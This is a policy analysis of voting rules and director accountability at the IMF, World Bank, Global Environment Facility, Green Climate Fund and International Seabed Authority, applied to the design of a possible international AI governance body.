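The best evidence on how large members use these meetings comes from *Board games*, in which Forster, Kentikelenis and Seabrooke analysed transcripts of 3,111 board discussions about low- and middle-income countries from 1995 to 2015. They counted a country as leading a discussion if its director was among the first five speakers and among the 20% of participants who spoke the most. The United States led 16% of the discussions, almost as many as Germany, Japan, France and the United Kingdom combined. Its share fell from nearly half in 1995 to under a tenth in 2015.

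Speaking early matters because it sets the subject for everyone else. One former director told researchers that his office would arrange for the Italians or somebody else to speak first, then ask the Fund's secretary for a particular slot. The United States could then speak at the end and appear to be joining a consensus.

Loans came with more conditions when the United States led the discussion or worked through its allies. American speeches may not have caused the conditions, since the United States may speak up most about programmes that were going to be strict anyway. The researchers controlled for the borrower's economy and for American geopolitical interests, which makes that explanation less likely but can't rule it out. They also cite a finding that most directors agree discussions take place in the "shadow of voting power".

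Directors rarely use their right to demand a formal vote, probably because one who expects to lose has little to gain from it.

### Two majorities at once

The IMF already requires a double majority for a few decisions. An amendment needs the support of three fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes, so any 77 of today's 191 members could block one, however few votes they had. Some reformers want the Fund to use double majorities much more widely. The change would give developing countries a reason to build coalitions, and it wouldn't require renegotiating quotas first.

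The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds environmental projects in developing countries, normally votes by double majority. Its founding Instrument sets up a Council of 32 members, each representing a constituency. Sixteen come from developing countries, fourteen from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. If consensus fails and a member asks for a vote, a proposal needs the support of both 60% of all participating countries and countries that have made 60% of all contributions.

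The GEF has about 185 participants, so about 75 of them can block a proposal even if they have never paid anything. Donors that gave more than 40% of the money can also block one. This is much better for a small state than votes by contribution alone, although it only helps the state block decisions.

Two details of the GEF Instrument would matter in an AI body. A Council member can cast the votes of each country in its constituency separately, so the count of countries reflects what each government wants. The Instrument also adds up contributions over the GEF's whole life, so a donor that stops paying keeps the voting weight of its past payments. If an AI treaty measured computing capacity cumulatively, countries would likewise keep voting weight for chips they had scrapped.

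The second measure also determines which great power gets a veto. If an AI body replaced contributions with computing capacity and kept the 60% threshold, a country with half of the world's capacity could block any decision alone but a rival with a quarter could not, so China would presumably object.

The GEF's Council meets twice a year and works almost entirely by consensus, so its double majority has been little tested as a way to settle disputes. Donors exert much of their influence before decisions reach the Council, when they negotiate a new round of funding every four years and attach policy recommendations to the money. A similar body for AI would give its largest contributors the same opportunity, whatever its voting rule.

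### Equal halves and a vote of last resort

The Green Climate Fund (GCF), which pays for climate projects in developing countries, balances developed and developing countries by giving each group twelve of the 24 seats on its board. Under its Governing Instrument, each member has one vote. Of the developing countries' seats, Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean get three each. The least developed countries get one, small island states get one, and developing countries outside those groups get one.

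The two halves are equal, but the states within each half are not equally represented. Nearly 40 small island states share one dedicated seat, and about 40 least developed countries share another. These seats guarantee both groups representation, but an individual island government gets less of a member's attention than it would in the average IMF constituency.

The GCF shows the risk of leaving the fallback for later. Its Governing Instrument, which governments approved in 2011, required the board to decide by consensus and to develop a procedure for cases where consensus failed. Until the board did so, each member could block any decision, including the decision to introduce voting.

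In July 2018 the board spent much of a meeting arguing over its agenda and approved no projects, and the executive director resigned. A year later the board agreed that, once members have exhausted efforts to reach consensus, a proposal can pass with four fifths of those present and voting. If all 24 vote, it needs 20 votes, so five opponents are always enough to stop it. Either half of the board can therefore still easily block a proposal, but a single member can't.

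It took more than seven years to replace every member's veto with a blocking minority of about a fifth. An AI treaty should include a fallback voting rule from the start, because otherwise the members who benefit from not having one will have to agree to add it.

### Voting in chambers

The International Seabed Authority, the regulator of deep-sea mining, divides its council more finely. Bräuninger, in *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work*, describes how its 36 seats are allotted:

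- four to the largest consumers of the minerals
- four to the largest investors in seabed mining
- four to major exporters that mine the same minerals on land
- six to developing countries with special interests
- eighteen to keep the council geographically balanced

The first three groups each form a chamber, a group whose members' votes the council also counts separately. Under the Authority's 1994 agreement, the developing countries from the last two groups together form a fourth chamber.

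If consensus fails, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three of the four largest consumers can therefore block a measure that the other 33 members support, but two can't, because a tie doesn't count as opposition. Decisions on distributing the benefits of mining require consensus.

If an AI body had a chamber for its two leading powers, the United States and China, that treatment of ties would determine how easily the chamber could block a decision. Under the Authority's wording, both states would have to object. If the treaty instead required a majority in favour in every chamber, either could block a decision alone.

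Bräuninger estimated what difference the chambers make. The Authority's documents record decisions but not how each state argued, so he used the positions that 150 states had taken at treaty negotiations between 1973 and 1975. He placed each state on ten-point scales for how much mining to allow, what fees to charge and how to share the revenue. He then calculated which policies would be stable under different voting rules, meaning that no coalition with enough votes would want to replace them.

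| Voting rule, applied to the 1996 council | Distance from large consumers to nearest stable policy | Distance from fourth chamber | Size of the stable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, 25 of 36 needed | 5.49 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| The Authority's actual rule | 3.66 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Weighted votes, with equal totals for each chamber | 2.06 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Two thirds overall and a majority in favour in every chamber | 0 | 0.10 | 2.99 |

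With one vote per state, the outcome would be far from what the United States, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom wanted. The actual rule brings it closer. The strictest rule allows outcomes that suit the large consumers perfectly, but it also makes the stable region, where nobody can assemble the votes to change a policy, about a hundred times larger than under the actual rule. The zero in the last row makes the strictest rule look somewhat better than it is, because a larger region is bound to come closer to everyone, and the council could just as easily get stuck at a point the consumers disliked.

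The positions were more than twenty years old when the first council met, and Bräuninger had to estimate positions for states that hadn't spoken on an issue. He also put all 24 remaining members in the fourth chamber, although the 1994 agreement includes only the developing ones. The exact distances therefore deserve little weight, but the general pattern is more believable because it follows from giving a minority a separate count.

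Chambers also depend on putting states that disagree into different groups. Between 1998 and 2000, a state's chamber explained about 40% of the variation in positions on sharing revenue. After new states took some of the seats in 2001, it explained 3% or less, so the chambers no longer reflected that dispute. An AI body would face this problem sooner, because a country could go from importing models to building them within a few years.

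The Authority's slowest task has been writing its rules for commercial mining. In 2021 Nauru used a treaty provision that gave the council two years to finish them. The council missed the July 2023 deadline and was still negotiating two years later. The chambers don't fully explain the delay, because many governments wanted a pause or a moratorium on mining and were in no hurry to finish the rules.

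The council does have one rule that prevents deadlock. When its technical commission recommends approving a company's plan of work, the plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the council, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If the council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. Because the high majority is needed to reject a plan rather than to approve it, a recommended plan is difficult to block. The rule favours mining companies, but a treaty could give the same advantage to a safety measure.

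### What a higher threshold costs

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, survey the main voting systems and find all of them unsatisfactory in some way. A higher threshold reduces what they call exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted. But it also makes decisions harder to reach, because more states have to agree.

A board of 25 directors with one vote each illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each director has an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others.

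| Votes needed | Most directors that can be outvoted | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (simple majority) | 12 | More than 99% |
| 17 (two thirds) | 8 | 95% |
| 22 (85%) | 3 | 23% |
| 25 (unanimity) | 0 | 0.4% |

Raising the threshold from a simple majority to two thirds protects four more directors and blocks almost no additional proposals. Raising it again to 85% protects five more, but most proposals then fail, even though each has the support of 20 directors on average. Real directors influence each other and bargain, so actual boards pass more proposals than this at high thresholds. But bargaining takes time, and directors whose extra votes are needed can demand concessions in return.

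Posner and Sykes expect groups of similar states to accept lower voting thresholds, since members who want the same things have less to fear from being outvoted. That prediction is discouraging for a body that includes both the United States and China. Forethought's survey of voting rules reports that security organisations are more likely than others to require unanimity. It also cites a survey of delegates to about 50 international organisations, who gave bodies that decided by consensus lower ratings for solving problems. These ratings reflect the delegates' perceptions, and bodies with harder problems may be the ones that insist on consensus.

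Posner and Sykes propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the total price rises with the square of the number bought, so ten votes on one issue would cost a hundred times as much as one. A state could spend heavily on the few questions that mattered most to it. Posner and Sykes concede that the idea may be too new for any organisation to adopt soon.

Using different thresholds for different decisions is more practical. *The Decision-Making Process* (1995), an analysis of the Seabed Authority's rules, argues that a body which only makes recommendations may need a different procedure from one that makes law or grants exclusive rights. An AI board could recommend a testing method by simple majority, because governments that disagreed could ignore it. A binding cap on training would need much broader support.

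Most decisions of the Council of the European Union need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population. Blocking a proposal on population grounds takes at least four states, so the three largest members can't do it by themselves. An AI treaty could use the same rule to let a great power block a proposal only if a few allies join it.

### A veto over AI rules

The leading AI states would probably reject that refinement for technical rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that they would negotiate a veto, and describes how one could work if AI chips enforced the rules themselves. Each major state or bloc would be an "approver", and the chips would accept a new rule only if every approver had signed it cryptographically. Smaller states could act together as one more approver, in effect a constituency with a veto,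 but they would first need a way to decide among themselves when to sign.

Requiring every signature would make joining less risky for a state by protecting it from rules that rivals had designed to slow down its chips. The paper also discusses a bolder argument, that AI development could affect everyone so severely that it should require the consent of all the major powers.

The same arrangement gives the most risk-tolerant approver control over how strict the rules can be. It could also fail badly in an emergency. If one state secretly found a way around the limits on its own chips, it could refuse to sign the update that would close the gap, and it would be the only country the rules did not bind for as long as it refused.

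The harm a veto does depends on what happens while the parties disagree. In the paper's scheme, each set of rules expires after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and the chips then lock. A single refusal to approve new rules could therefore shut down data centres everywhere, giving the state that refused enormous leverage. The paper suggests letting a majority of approvers extend the existing rules. That prevents the shutdown but keeps the old rules in force, even in an emergency where those rules may be the problem.

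An AI body should probably allow vetoes over permanent technical rules but not over short emergency measures. The IMF similarly allows a veto over changes to its treaty but not over crisis loans. In both draft treaties for an AI agency, the Director-General's emergency limits lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them, so delay helps those who oppose the limits. The agency could instead adapt the Seabed Authority's rule for mining plans, so that a temporary halt would continue for a fixed period unless a large majority, including most members of every chamber, voted to lift it.

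A great power would reasonably want that period to be short, because a mistaken halt could cost its companies billions of dollars and let a rival catch up. It would also keep some practical power to refuse, whatever the treaty said. If the model is running in an American data centre and Washington will not switch it off, 24 directors who vote against Washington cannot switch it off themselves.

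## To whom a director answers

A director at the IMF or the World Bank speaks and votes for the countries in the constituency and also helps run the institution, which pays the salaries of the director and the director's advisers. According to Martinez-Diaz, the World Bank's internal website described this combination of roles as a "dual function", but neither institution's founding treaty or by-laws mentioned it explicitly.

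Under the IMF's treaty, the Managing Director and staff owe their duty "entirely to the Fund", but there is no such rule for directors. François Gianviti, for many years the Fund's chief lawyer, nevertheless argued that directors are not obliged to follow the instructions of the countries that chose them, and that a vote cast against instructions is still valid. *Effective representation and the role of coalitions within the IMF* (Woods and Lombardi, 2005) contrasts a director's position with that of a delegate to the UN General Assembly, who acts for only one country.

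The two jobs can conflict. The treaty requires the board to lend only with adequate safeguards. A director who backed a loan without them because a member of the constituency needed the money would breach that duty, even if every member approved.

The founders disagreed about which job should come first. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, wanted part-time directors from the top of national treasuries and central banks, who would think of themselves mainly as international officials. The US Treasury wanted full-time directors in Washington under closer political control, and it won. Directors still had a good deal of freedom in the 1940s because communicating with home was slow and expensive. Today a finance ministry can read a board paper at the same time as its director and email instructions before the meeting.

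### How governments control a director

Governments have the most control over a director before the term begins. The IMF's treaty sets no qualifications for directors, so a group can choose anyone. The country next in the rotation usually names the candidate, so the new director owes the job mainly to one finance ministry, often the director's past and future employer.

**Instructions** vary a great deal. The Nordic-Baltic director works from drafts that the other capitals in the group have seen, while some directors prepare positions in their Washington offices and hardly consult officials outside their own country. Murilo Portugal, who was an IMF director, complained that some industrial countries decide at home and send instructions so narrow that their directors cannot help build a consensus.

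American law gives the US director little discretion. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and Congress has repeatedly ordered the Secretary of the Treasury to instruct American directors to support or oppose particular kinds of loan. If the director ignored an instruction, the vote would still count at the Fund on Gianviti's reading, but the director would probably lose the job.

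**Reporting** is mostly voluntary. When Woods and Lombardi wrote, the Fund's governors had adopted almost no rules on directors' conduct beyond a by-law requiring them to give the work the time it needs. The Nordic-Baltic office nevertheless summarised the board's most important discussions and the positions it had taken twice a year, and from spring 2004 the group's ministries and central banks published these reports online.

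Denying a director reappointment is a weaker threat than it looks. By Martinez-Diaz's figures, the median IMF director between 1990 and 2007 had been in office for only about two years, the length of one term. A director whose country is about to hand over the seat has no second term to lose. The next job at home is probably a bigger incentive, since directors were 53 on average and most had years of work ahead of them. That makes them careful to please their own government, but a Brazilian director's career does not depend on other countries in the constituency, such as Haiti.

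The IMF's treaty gives countries no power to **recall** the elected director who represents them, meaning to remove that director before the term ends. Joseph Gold, a former chief lawyer of the IMF, wrote in 1974 that a member could persuade its director to resign but had no right to require it. The directors' ethics committee could not remove a director either. Under the 2000 code of conduct, it could at most warn a director and send the warning to the relevant governor.

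The five largest members could dismiss the directors they appointed at will until 2016, when they lost the right to appoint them. By Gold's reasoning, the American director should now have the same protection from dismissal as the other directors. This probably won't matter in practice, because a government can still end its own official's employment.

In 2025, an Indian cabinet committee terminated the services of the country's IMF director, Krishnamurthy Subramanian, from 30 April, six months before his three-year appointment was due to end (The Week, *Govt terminates services of IMF ED K V Subramanian*, 2025). The government gave no official reason. The IMF board was due to consider a new $1.3 billion loan to Pakistan on 9 May, and India temporarily gave the role to its World Bank director, Parameswaran Iyer (The Week, *World Bank ED Parameswaran Iyer to represent India at IMF board*,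 2025).

Subramanian's elected term ran until the end of October 2026 by the Fund's calendar. Deccan Herald's *Indian govt decided to terminate services of Subramanian* quotes an IMF spokesperson as saying that ending a director's service was "a decision for member countries to make". The spokesperson also said the Indian government had made the decision to end Subramanian's service, although he represented Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka too. So in practice the country that supplies a director can recall that person, whatever the treaty provides, but the other countries the director represents cannot.

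### One government or twenty

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the governments are the principals and the director is the agent they rely on to act for them. Copelovitch (2014) calls it "common agency" when several principals share an agent. He applies the term to the IMF as a whole and argues that its lending depends on how strongly its five largest shareholders feel and how much their interests conflict. A constituency has the same problem on a smaller scale.

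Suppose a director represents 20 governments. On a proposed loan, eight want a yes vote, five want a no vote and seven don't reply. Either vote would defy some governments, but the director could justify it by pointing to instructions from others. The director could also reasonably defend abstaining. This makes it hard for any one government to show that the director did something wrong, so the director is free to follow a personal view or the wishes of their home government.

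Watching the director also takes work, and the benefits go to the whole group. If one small finance ministry spends a week reading board papers and catches a mistake, the other 19 members gain too. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the job to somebody else, and many have no official to spare for it.

A director who represents one government has none of these difficulties. The seven IMF directors in this position together hold about 44% of the votes, while the other 18 represent an average of ten countries each. All 25 have the same term and the same right to speak, but the United States can find out exactly what its director did and replace them, while most members of a large constituency can't realistically do either.

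The difference also affects bargaining. When the American director says that Washington will not accept a proposal, colleagues know that arguing is pointless and that they will have to change the proposal. The director for 20 countries cannot convincingly say the same, because everyone knows that some of the 20 probably have no position. A director for many countries can therefore have more personal freedom than the American director and still get less for the countries they represent.

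### What the 2008 evaluation found

The most thorough official study of these questions is *Governance of the IMF* (2008), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is independent of the Fund's management and at arm's length from its board. The office judged the Fund on effectiveness, efficiency, accountability and voice, meaning the ability of members and others to have their views heard. It commissioned background papers and surveyed national authorities, board members and senior staff.

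The evaluators rated the Fund highest on effectiveness, because it could act quickly in a crisis, and lowest on accountability and voice. They found no agreed standards for judging the Fund's actions, and thought the board spent too much time on daily business and too little on supervising management. A board has difficulty holding managers to account for decisions it helped to make.

In the surveys, 69% of senior staff wanted a smaller board (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, 2008). A smaller board might well debate strategy better, but it would worsen the problem of many principals. If today's board shrank to 20 seats and kept its seven single-country seats, the remaining members would have to share 13 seats in groups of about 14. Senior staff also have an interest in the board's size, since the board supervises them.

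Martinez-Diaz belonged to the evaluation team, and his comparison of international boards was one of its background papers. He identified four roles that a board might play. It can give governments a political check on the staff, serve as a forum for all members, think about long-term strategy, or police management's performance. He then collected features of each board that should help or hinder these roles, such as directors' ages, the length of their terms, how easily governments can remove them, how often they meet and how they vote. The organisations fell into three models:

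| Model | Examples | Political check | Forum for members | Strategy | Policing management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate and control | IMF, World Bank, regional development banks | Strong | Medium | Weak | Weak |
| Direct representation | OECD, European Investment Bank | Medium | Strong | Medium | Medium |
| Constituency-based oversight | World Health Organization, Global Environment Facility | Weak | Strong | Weak | Medium |

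These ratings are his judgments about how well each design suits a role, not measurements of how well the boards performed. The name of the last model is misleading, because members of the World Health Organization's board hold regional seats and do not cast votes for a list of countries. That model's strong rating as a forum is due in large part to equal or double-majority voting, so an AI body could not expect the same result from constituencies alone.

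The comparison is most useful for showing the drawbacks of close control. Short terms and easy removal keep directors loyal to their governments, but they also produce boards that know less and think less about the long run. Martinez-Diaz suggested terms of at least three years at the IMF, along with stronger ways to hold directors to account. Without that accountability, longer terms would leave a group stuck with a bad director for longer.

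The follow-up was slow. The board first set up a working group of directors to review the recommendations and suggest how to organise further work, according to the IMF's *Report of the Executive Board Working Group* (2008). Ten years later, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office published an update on what had become of its recommendations. The boldest was to activate the Council, a body of ministers that the treaty allows for and that could give the board binding political direction, but governments have still not done so.

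### Brazil's director and the Greek loan

On 29 July 2013 the IMF's board approved a payment of €1.7 billion to Greece, part of a much larger rescue. Paulo Nogueira Batista, the director for Brazil and ten other countries, abstained. Unusually, he explained why in a public statement two days later. He said that Greece had carried out its reforms badly and that the Fund's forecasts for growth and debt were too optimistic. VOA, the American broadcaster, reported that he also warned that Greece might default on the Fund if its European partners abandoned it.

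Brazil's finance minister, Guido Mantega, disowned the abstention the next day. He phoned Christine Lagarde, then the Fund's Managing Director, to say that Brazil supported the payment, and he called the director home to explain himself. *Brazil supports IMF aid to Greece and summons delegate back home* (MercoPress, 2013) quotes Mantega as saying that Batista had "neither consulted with nor received permission from the government". *Mantega says Brazil will support IMF's plan to help Greece* (Cruz, 2013), from Brazil's state news agency, gives the same account.

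The abstention did not affect the result, because the United States and the European countries had enough votes to approve the payment without him. The phone call could not have changed the vote, because a vote against a government's wishes is still valid.

The Washington Examiner's *Brazil did not support IMF aid payment for Greece* reports that Batista said he had been giving his own opinion, not the view of the eleven countries. A director can express a personal opinion in a speech, but under the unit vote, Batista's abstention withheld the votes of all eleven. *Statement by Guido Mantega* (Mantega 2013), given to the Fund's ministerial committee that April, lists them as Brazil, Cape Verde, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guyana, Haiti, Nicaragua, Panama, Suriname, Timor-Leste, and Trinidad and Tobago.

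VOA, MercoPress and the Brazilian agency all quote Batista or Mantega, but no one from the other ten governments. Those governments could have complained to Brazil or asked another director to put their support for Greece on the record. They could not recall Batista, and would have had to wait until the late 2014 election to choose someone else or join another group.

Colombia had left Brazil's group in 2012 for the one led by Mexico, Spain and Venezuela. Its central bank governor did not say whether a disagreement with Brazil was the reason. Colombia brought 8,477 votes, more than twice as many as the three countries that joined Brazil's group at the time, according to *Colombia ditches Brazil at IMF* (2012), and it joined its new group's leadership rotation. Haiti could have left too, but with far fewer votes it could hardly have expected the same terms.

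Batista kept his job. Brazil later attributed the episode to a misunderstanding, and Mantega reaffirmed his support for the director, according to the Greek Reporter. Mantega also told the Financial Times that the austerity Europe had demanded of Greece was "excessive" (City A.M., *Brazilian finance minister calls for review of “excessive” austerity requirements for Greece*), so he and Batista had similar views on the substance. Batista still held the seat in June 2015, when he was about to leave for the new BRICS development bank (Máximo, 2015, *Brazilian economist quits IMF to become vice-president at BRICS bank*).

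Batista's main worry was whether Greece could repay the Fund, which is what an officer of the institution should worry about. Greece did miss a payment to the IMF in June 2015, though it cleared the debt within weeks and later repaid its loans early. Batista did this part of his job reasonably well, but he failed as a representative of the eleven countries in his constituency because he used their votes without even his own government's approval.

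### Delegates or trustees

Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as instructed, from trustees, who use their own judgment on behalf of the people they represent. Keynes wanted the IMF's directors to be something close to trustees, and so did Portugal, who compared the board to a central bank. Governments often want low interest rates before an election and regret the inflation afterwards, so many countries let central bankers set rates without taking orders. Similarly, a government might want the IMF to be lenient with a friendly country now, even if that would damage the Fund later.

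Portugal proposed that directors, including those of the largest members, serve a single term of perhaps six years, during which their own governments could still instruct them but could not remove them. To prevent abuse, the ministerial Council could dismiss a director, and each minister on it would have one vote. The United States could veto these changes, and it is hard to imagine Congress giving up its control over the American director. Portugal was also arguing for more freedom for people in his own position, though his argument could still be right.

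Woods and Lombardi doubt that the IMF's board can be compared to an independent central bank. People can judge a central bank by its results, because its task is fairly narrow and inflation is easy to measure. The IMF's board makes broader political choices, with winners and losers, and there is no similar measure of its performance. They conclude that directors need to answer more directly to the countries they represent.

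An AI board would be even harder to judge by results. If it halted the release of a model and no disaster followed, nobody could be sure whether the halt had prevented one. That weakens the case for independent directors, since voters and governments would have little basis for holding them to account afterwards.

But strict instructions would work badly for many small countries. A government with no AI specialists cannot form its own view of a technical evaluation in a few days. If it had to send an instruction, it might copy a larger ally's or rely on a company's lobbyists. A competent director with access to the evaluators could easily serve that government better.

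Whether a director votes independently or on instruction should probably depend on the type of decision. A director should be free to say honestly whether a model passed a test, even if the answer annoys a government, because that is a question of evidence. Whether to cap training is a political question about who bears the burden, so the governments that must enforce a cap should decide how their votes go. The two kinds of question will sometimes be hard to separate, because governments that dislike a cap will be tempted to dispute the evidence for it. The great powers would probably instruct their directors on both, whatever the treaty required.

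### Making a director answer to the whole group

A right of recall would fill the most obvious gap in the IMF's rules, but its value to small countries depends on how the constituency counts votes. Brazil had 57% of its constituency's votes in Woods and Lombardi's figures. If recall had needed a majority of weighted votes, the other members could not have removed a Brazilian director on their own. With one vote per country, any six of the eleven members could have done so in 2013.

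Brazil could then have left at the next election. Its partners together had only about 1% of the Fund's total vote, even when Colombia was still in the group, so they would have struggled to win a seat on their own. Small countries would therefore rarely use such a power, though the threat of it might make a director more responsive to them.

Recall could also make a board too dependent on governments. A government might remove a director days before an important vote because the evidence had persuaded the director to vote against the government's wishes. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by delaying a recall for 30 days, except in cases of misconduct, so that the director could still vote on matters already before the board.

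Publishing votes and statements is easier and probably more useful. Brazil's ten partners might never have learned the reasons for the Greek abstention if Batista had not announced them himself. Members of a constituency could receive a record of every vote, with a short explanation, within a day or two, and the public could see it later. The board would have to withhold details of dangerous capabilities, but it could usually still publish how each director voted. Directors may find it harder to compromise if they know that voters at home are watching. Delaying public release by a few months would help, while still letting the group judge its director before the next election.

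A written mandate could have prevented the 2013 dispute. The constituency would agree in advance which decisions need consultation, how long governments have to reply, what the director should do if they disagree, and whether silence counts as consent. Portugal suggested a similar code of conduct for the IMF, with good practices for representing countries and a duty to report to them.

For an AI body, the rule that would matter most is what happens when a country does not reply to the director. If silence counts as consent, a director can ignore the countries with the fewest officials, but if every country must reply, one overworked ministry can stop the whole group from voting. A reasonable compromise would be to let the director act after the deadline but require a written explanation to any country that had not replied. Under the draft treaties that allow 30-day emergency limits, the group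 would have time to consult before the board voted on an extension.

Joint performance reviews would give small countries a say without a public fight. Portugal proposed confidential, anonymous evaluations of each director by fellow directors and by the countries represented. Anonymity would be easy to keep in a group of 20 but nearly impossible in India's group of four, where each partner could guess who had written what. Fellow directors' opinions need some caution, because they may like a colleague who never causes trouble even if that director is of no use to the constituency. The reviews would carry more weight if the group had to read them before choosing its next director.

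National parliaments could question directors, as Woods and Lombardi recommend. The US Congress already demands reports from the American director at the IMF, and congressional investigators have reviewed aspects of the board's work. But in a shared constituency, hearings could make the imbalance worse. If only the Canadian parliament questions a Canadian director, the director has one more reason to put Canada first.

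Appearing before every parliament would take too long. A director for 15 African countries who gave each parliament two days a year, including travel, would spend 30 working days on it. A joint hearing by video, with one or two legislators from each country, would take an afternoon. Legislators from the smallest countries would ask their questions first.

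## What holding the seat is worth to a country

A director answers mainly to their home government, so one would expect that country to get more out of the institution than the others in the group. It often seems to, but the gain is not always money. Developing countries on the World Bank's board borrow more from it. African countries that hold an IMF seat do not appear to get larger loans, but their loans come with more conditions, which could be a benefit or a burden.

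### Why a plain comparison misleads

Simply comparing countries that hold seats with countries that don't can overstate what a seat is worth, because well-connected countries may be more likely to hold seats and may borrow more anyway. Suppose 20 countries share four seats. Five have good connections and borrow $100 million a year whether or not they hold a seat, while the other 15 borrow $50 million. If three well-connected countries and one other hold the seats, the seat-holders borrow $87.5 million on average and the rest about $56 million. A seat would then appear to bring in about $31 million a year, even though holding one doesn't change what any country borrows.

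Whatever wins a country a seat may also win it better terms, which creates a selection problem. Luongo (2025), in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, describes three ways this could happen at the IMF. Governments that are good at dealing with the IMF may also be good at getting seats. A government that expects a crisis may try harder for a seat, and it would have borrowed more anyway. Great powers may also press groups to elect cooperative countries. All three would make a seat look more valuable than it is.

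Comparing each country with itself in other years accounts for permanent advantages, such as old ties to Washington, but not for a government seeing a crisis coming, which changes from year to year. To rule that out, researchers need seats that change hands for reasons unrelated to what the countries want or need.

### Two African groups that take turns

The IMF's two African constituencies rotated their seats in an order set well in advance, so until a third African seat was added in 2024, the assignment of seats was close to random. Luongo treats this rotation as a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher determine who holds the seat.

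The study covers members of both groups from 1980 to 2019, and its main analysis has 1,637 observations, each of one country in one year. A country counts as holding the seat if either the director or the alternate is one of its nationals. The outcome is the number of conditions, meaning policy changes that the IMF requires of a borrower, that fell due that year. Luongo counts only conditions on non-concessional loans, which lack the subsidised terms the Fund offers its poorest members. The data contain 10,966 conditions from 337 loan programmes, and years without a programme count as zero. The estimate comes from a regression:

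conditions = β × seat + controls + country effect + year effect

"Seat" is 1 if the country holds the seat and 0 if not, so β is the number of extra conditions that go with holding it. The country effect accounts for permanent differences between countries, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected all of them at once, such as a debt crisis.

Luongo estimates β at 4.3 extra conditions a year, with a standard error of 1.33 and a 95% range of roughly 1.7 to 6.9. The estimate equals about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It is 4.4 with a longer list of controls, including foreign aid, debt and membership of the UN Security Council.

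Part of the increase may come from seat-holders having IMF programmes more often. They were 16 percentage points more likely to be in one in a given year, although this result is not statistically significant with the full controls. But the increase also appears in years when countries had a programme, for which a separate count model implies about 43% more conditions for seat-holders.

The result holds up less well when Luongo applies the same kind of count model to all years, including those without a programme. The effect is then significant with basic controls but not with the full set. The direction of the result therefore looks fairly solid, but its size depends on the model.

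Luongo finds no effect on the size of loans. That analysis has only 112 observations, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. An earlier study by Malan found larger programmes for board members, but it did not use the rotation. Selection may explain the different results, or the African groups may differ from the rest of the Fund.

The design depends on countries actually taking turns. Luongo checked this by trying to predict when a country would gain the seat. A model that included the time since the country's last turn explained about 55% of the variation, while one with only political and economic factors explained essentially none. But countries with faster growth and weaker state capacity were somewhat more likely to get the seat, and some members may never get a turn. IMF employees told Luongo they had no reason to think anyone had manipulated the order, but could not rule it out.

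### Why a government might want more conditions

Most research on the IMF assumes that borrowers want fewer conditions. If so, holding the seat makes a country worse off, perhaps because great powers use conditions to discipline board members.

Luongo argues instead that a seat on the IMF's board gives a small country influence over its own loans. The United States cares about many IMF loans but not very much about any particular loan to, say, Kenya, whereas Kenya cares a great deal about its own. A small country cannot outvote the United States, but its director sees who supported what and why, and can embarrass the United States by dissenting or telling other governments. Disagreements also reach the press, as when about half the board reportedly had concerns about a recent loan to Argentina. Public disagreement makes the Fund look less legitimate, which could encourage members to turn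 to rival lenders. So the great powers let the small country shape its own loan, and in return it goes along with their control of most other business.

The country might use that influence to ask for conditions that help its government stay in power. A finance minister who already wants to cut pensions can say that the IMF insisted. Conditions can also reassure investors that reforms will happen. Luongo therefore divided the conditions by type, and measured each effect in standard deviations so that they are comparable:

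| Type of condition | Examples | Effect of holding the seat | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Pay limits, employment law, pensions | +0.21 | 0.03 to 0.39 |
| Green and inclusive growth | Social spending, anti-corruption measures, environmental rules | +0.47 | 0.27 to 0.67 |
| Washington Consensus | Privatisation, debt, freer trade and investment | +0.28 | −0.04 to 0.59 |

Luongo expected labour conditions to increase because they weaken unions that might organise protests, and expected green and inclusive conditions to increase because voters like them. The last group of conditions contains reforms that the United States tends to favour and borrowers tend to dislike. Its increase is not statistically significant, which Luongo takes as evidence against coercion.

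This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The estimate for Washington Consensus conditions is higher than the one for labour conditions, and it is not statistically significant only because it is less precise. The data are therefore compatible with seat-holders also getting more of the conditions they dislike. The result for green and inclusive conditions is the strongest evidence, since the effect is larger and much clearer.

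In a January 2025 draft, Luongo tried to test the political benefit directly. In surveys of African countries between 1999 and 2016, presidents whose governments had entered a programme while holding the seat had approval about 13 points higher than those whose governments had entered one without it. But in one version of the analysis, the overall effect of holding the seat on approval was negative. Luongo also found that the opposition was 45 points less likely to gain votes at the next election, but that estimate deserves almost no weight because it rests on only four elections in countries that had held the seat. The August version drops both tests in favour of the breakdown by type of condition.

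Even if Luongo is right that governments gain from holding the seat, the people they govern may not. Workers who lose bargaining power because their finance minister asked the IMF for labour reforms would be unlikely to see the seat as a national benefit.

### More money from the World Bank

The World Bank has two main lending arms. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) lends mostly to middle-income countries, and the International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest. In *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, Kaja and Werker (2010) analysed whether developing countries received more funding from either arm while they served on the Bank's board.

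Kaja and Werker found that countries on the World Bank's board could expect more than twice as much IBRD funding as countries off it. The average bonus was $60 million, and it was larger in years when many countries wanted IBRD loans, especially for countries in the most influential seats. A typical country off the board therefore probably received less than $60 million, so the bonus would matter a good deal to a small economy. They found no significant effect on IDA funding.

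The IBRD result could overstate the value of a seat, because most seats at the Bank do not rotate through every member, and countries that are already influential may be more likely to hold them. Brazil, for example, is influential whether or not it has a director. The larger bonus in years of high demand is more suggestive of an effect from the seat itself, since that is when having a director should help most. But influential countries would also do well when money was scarce.

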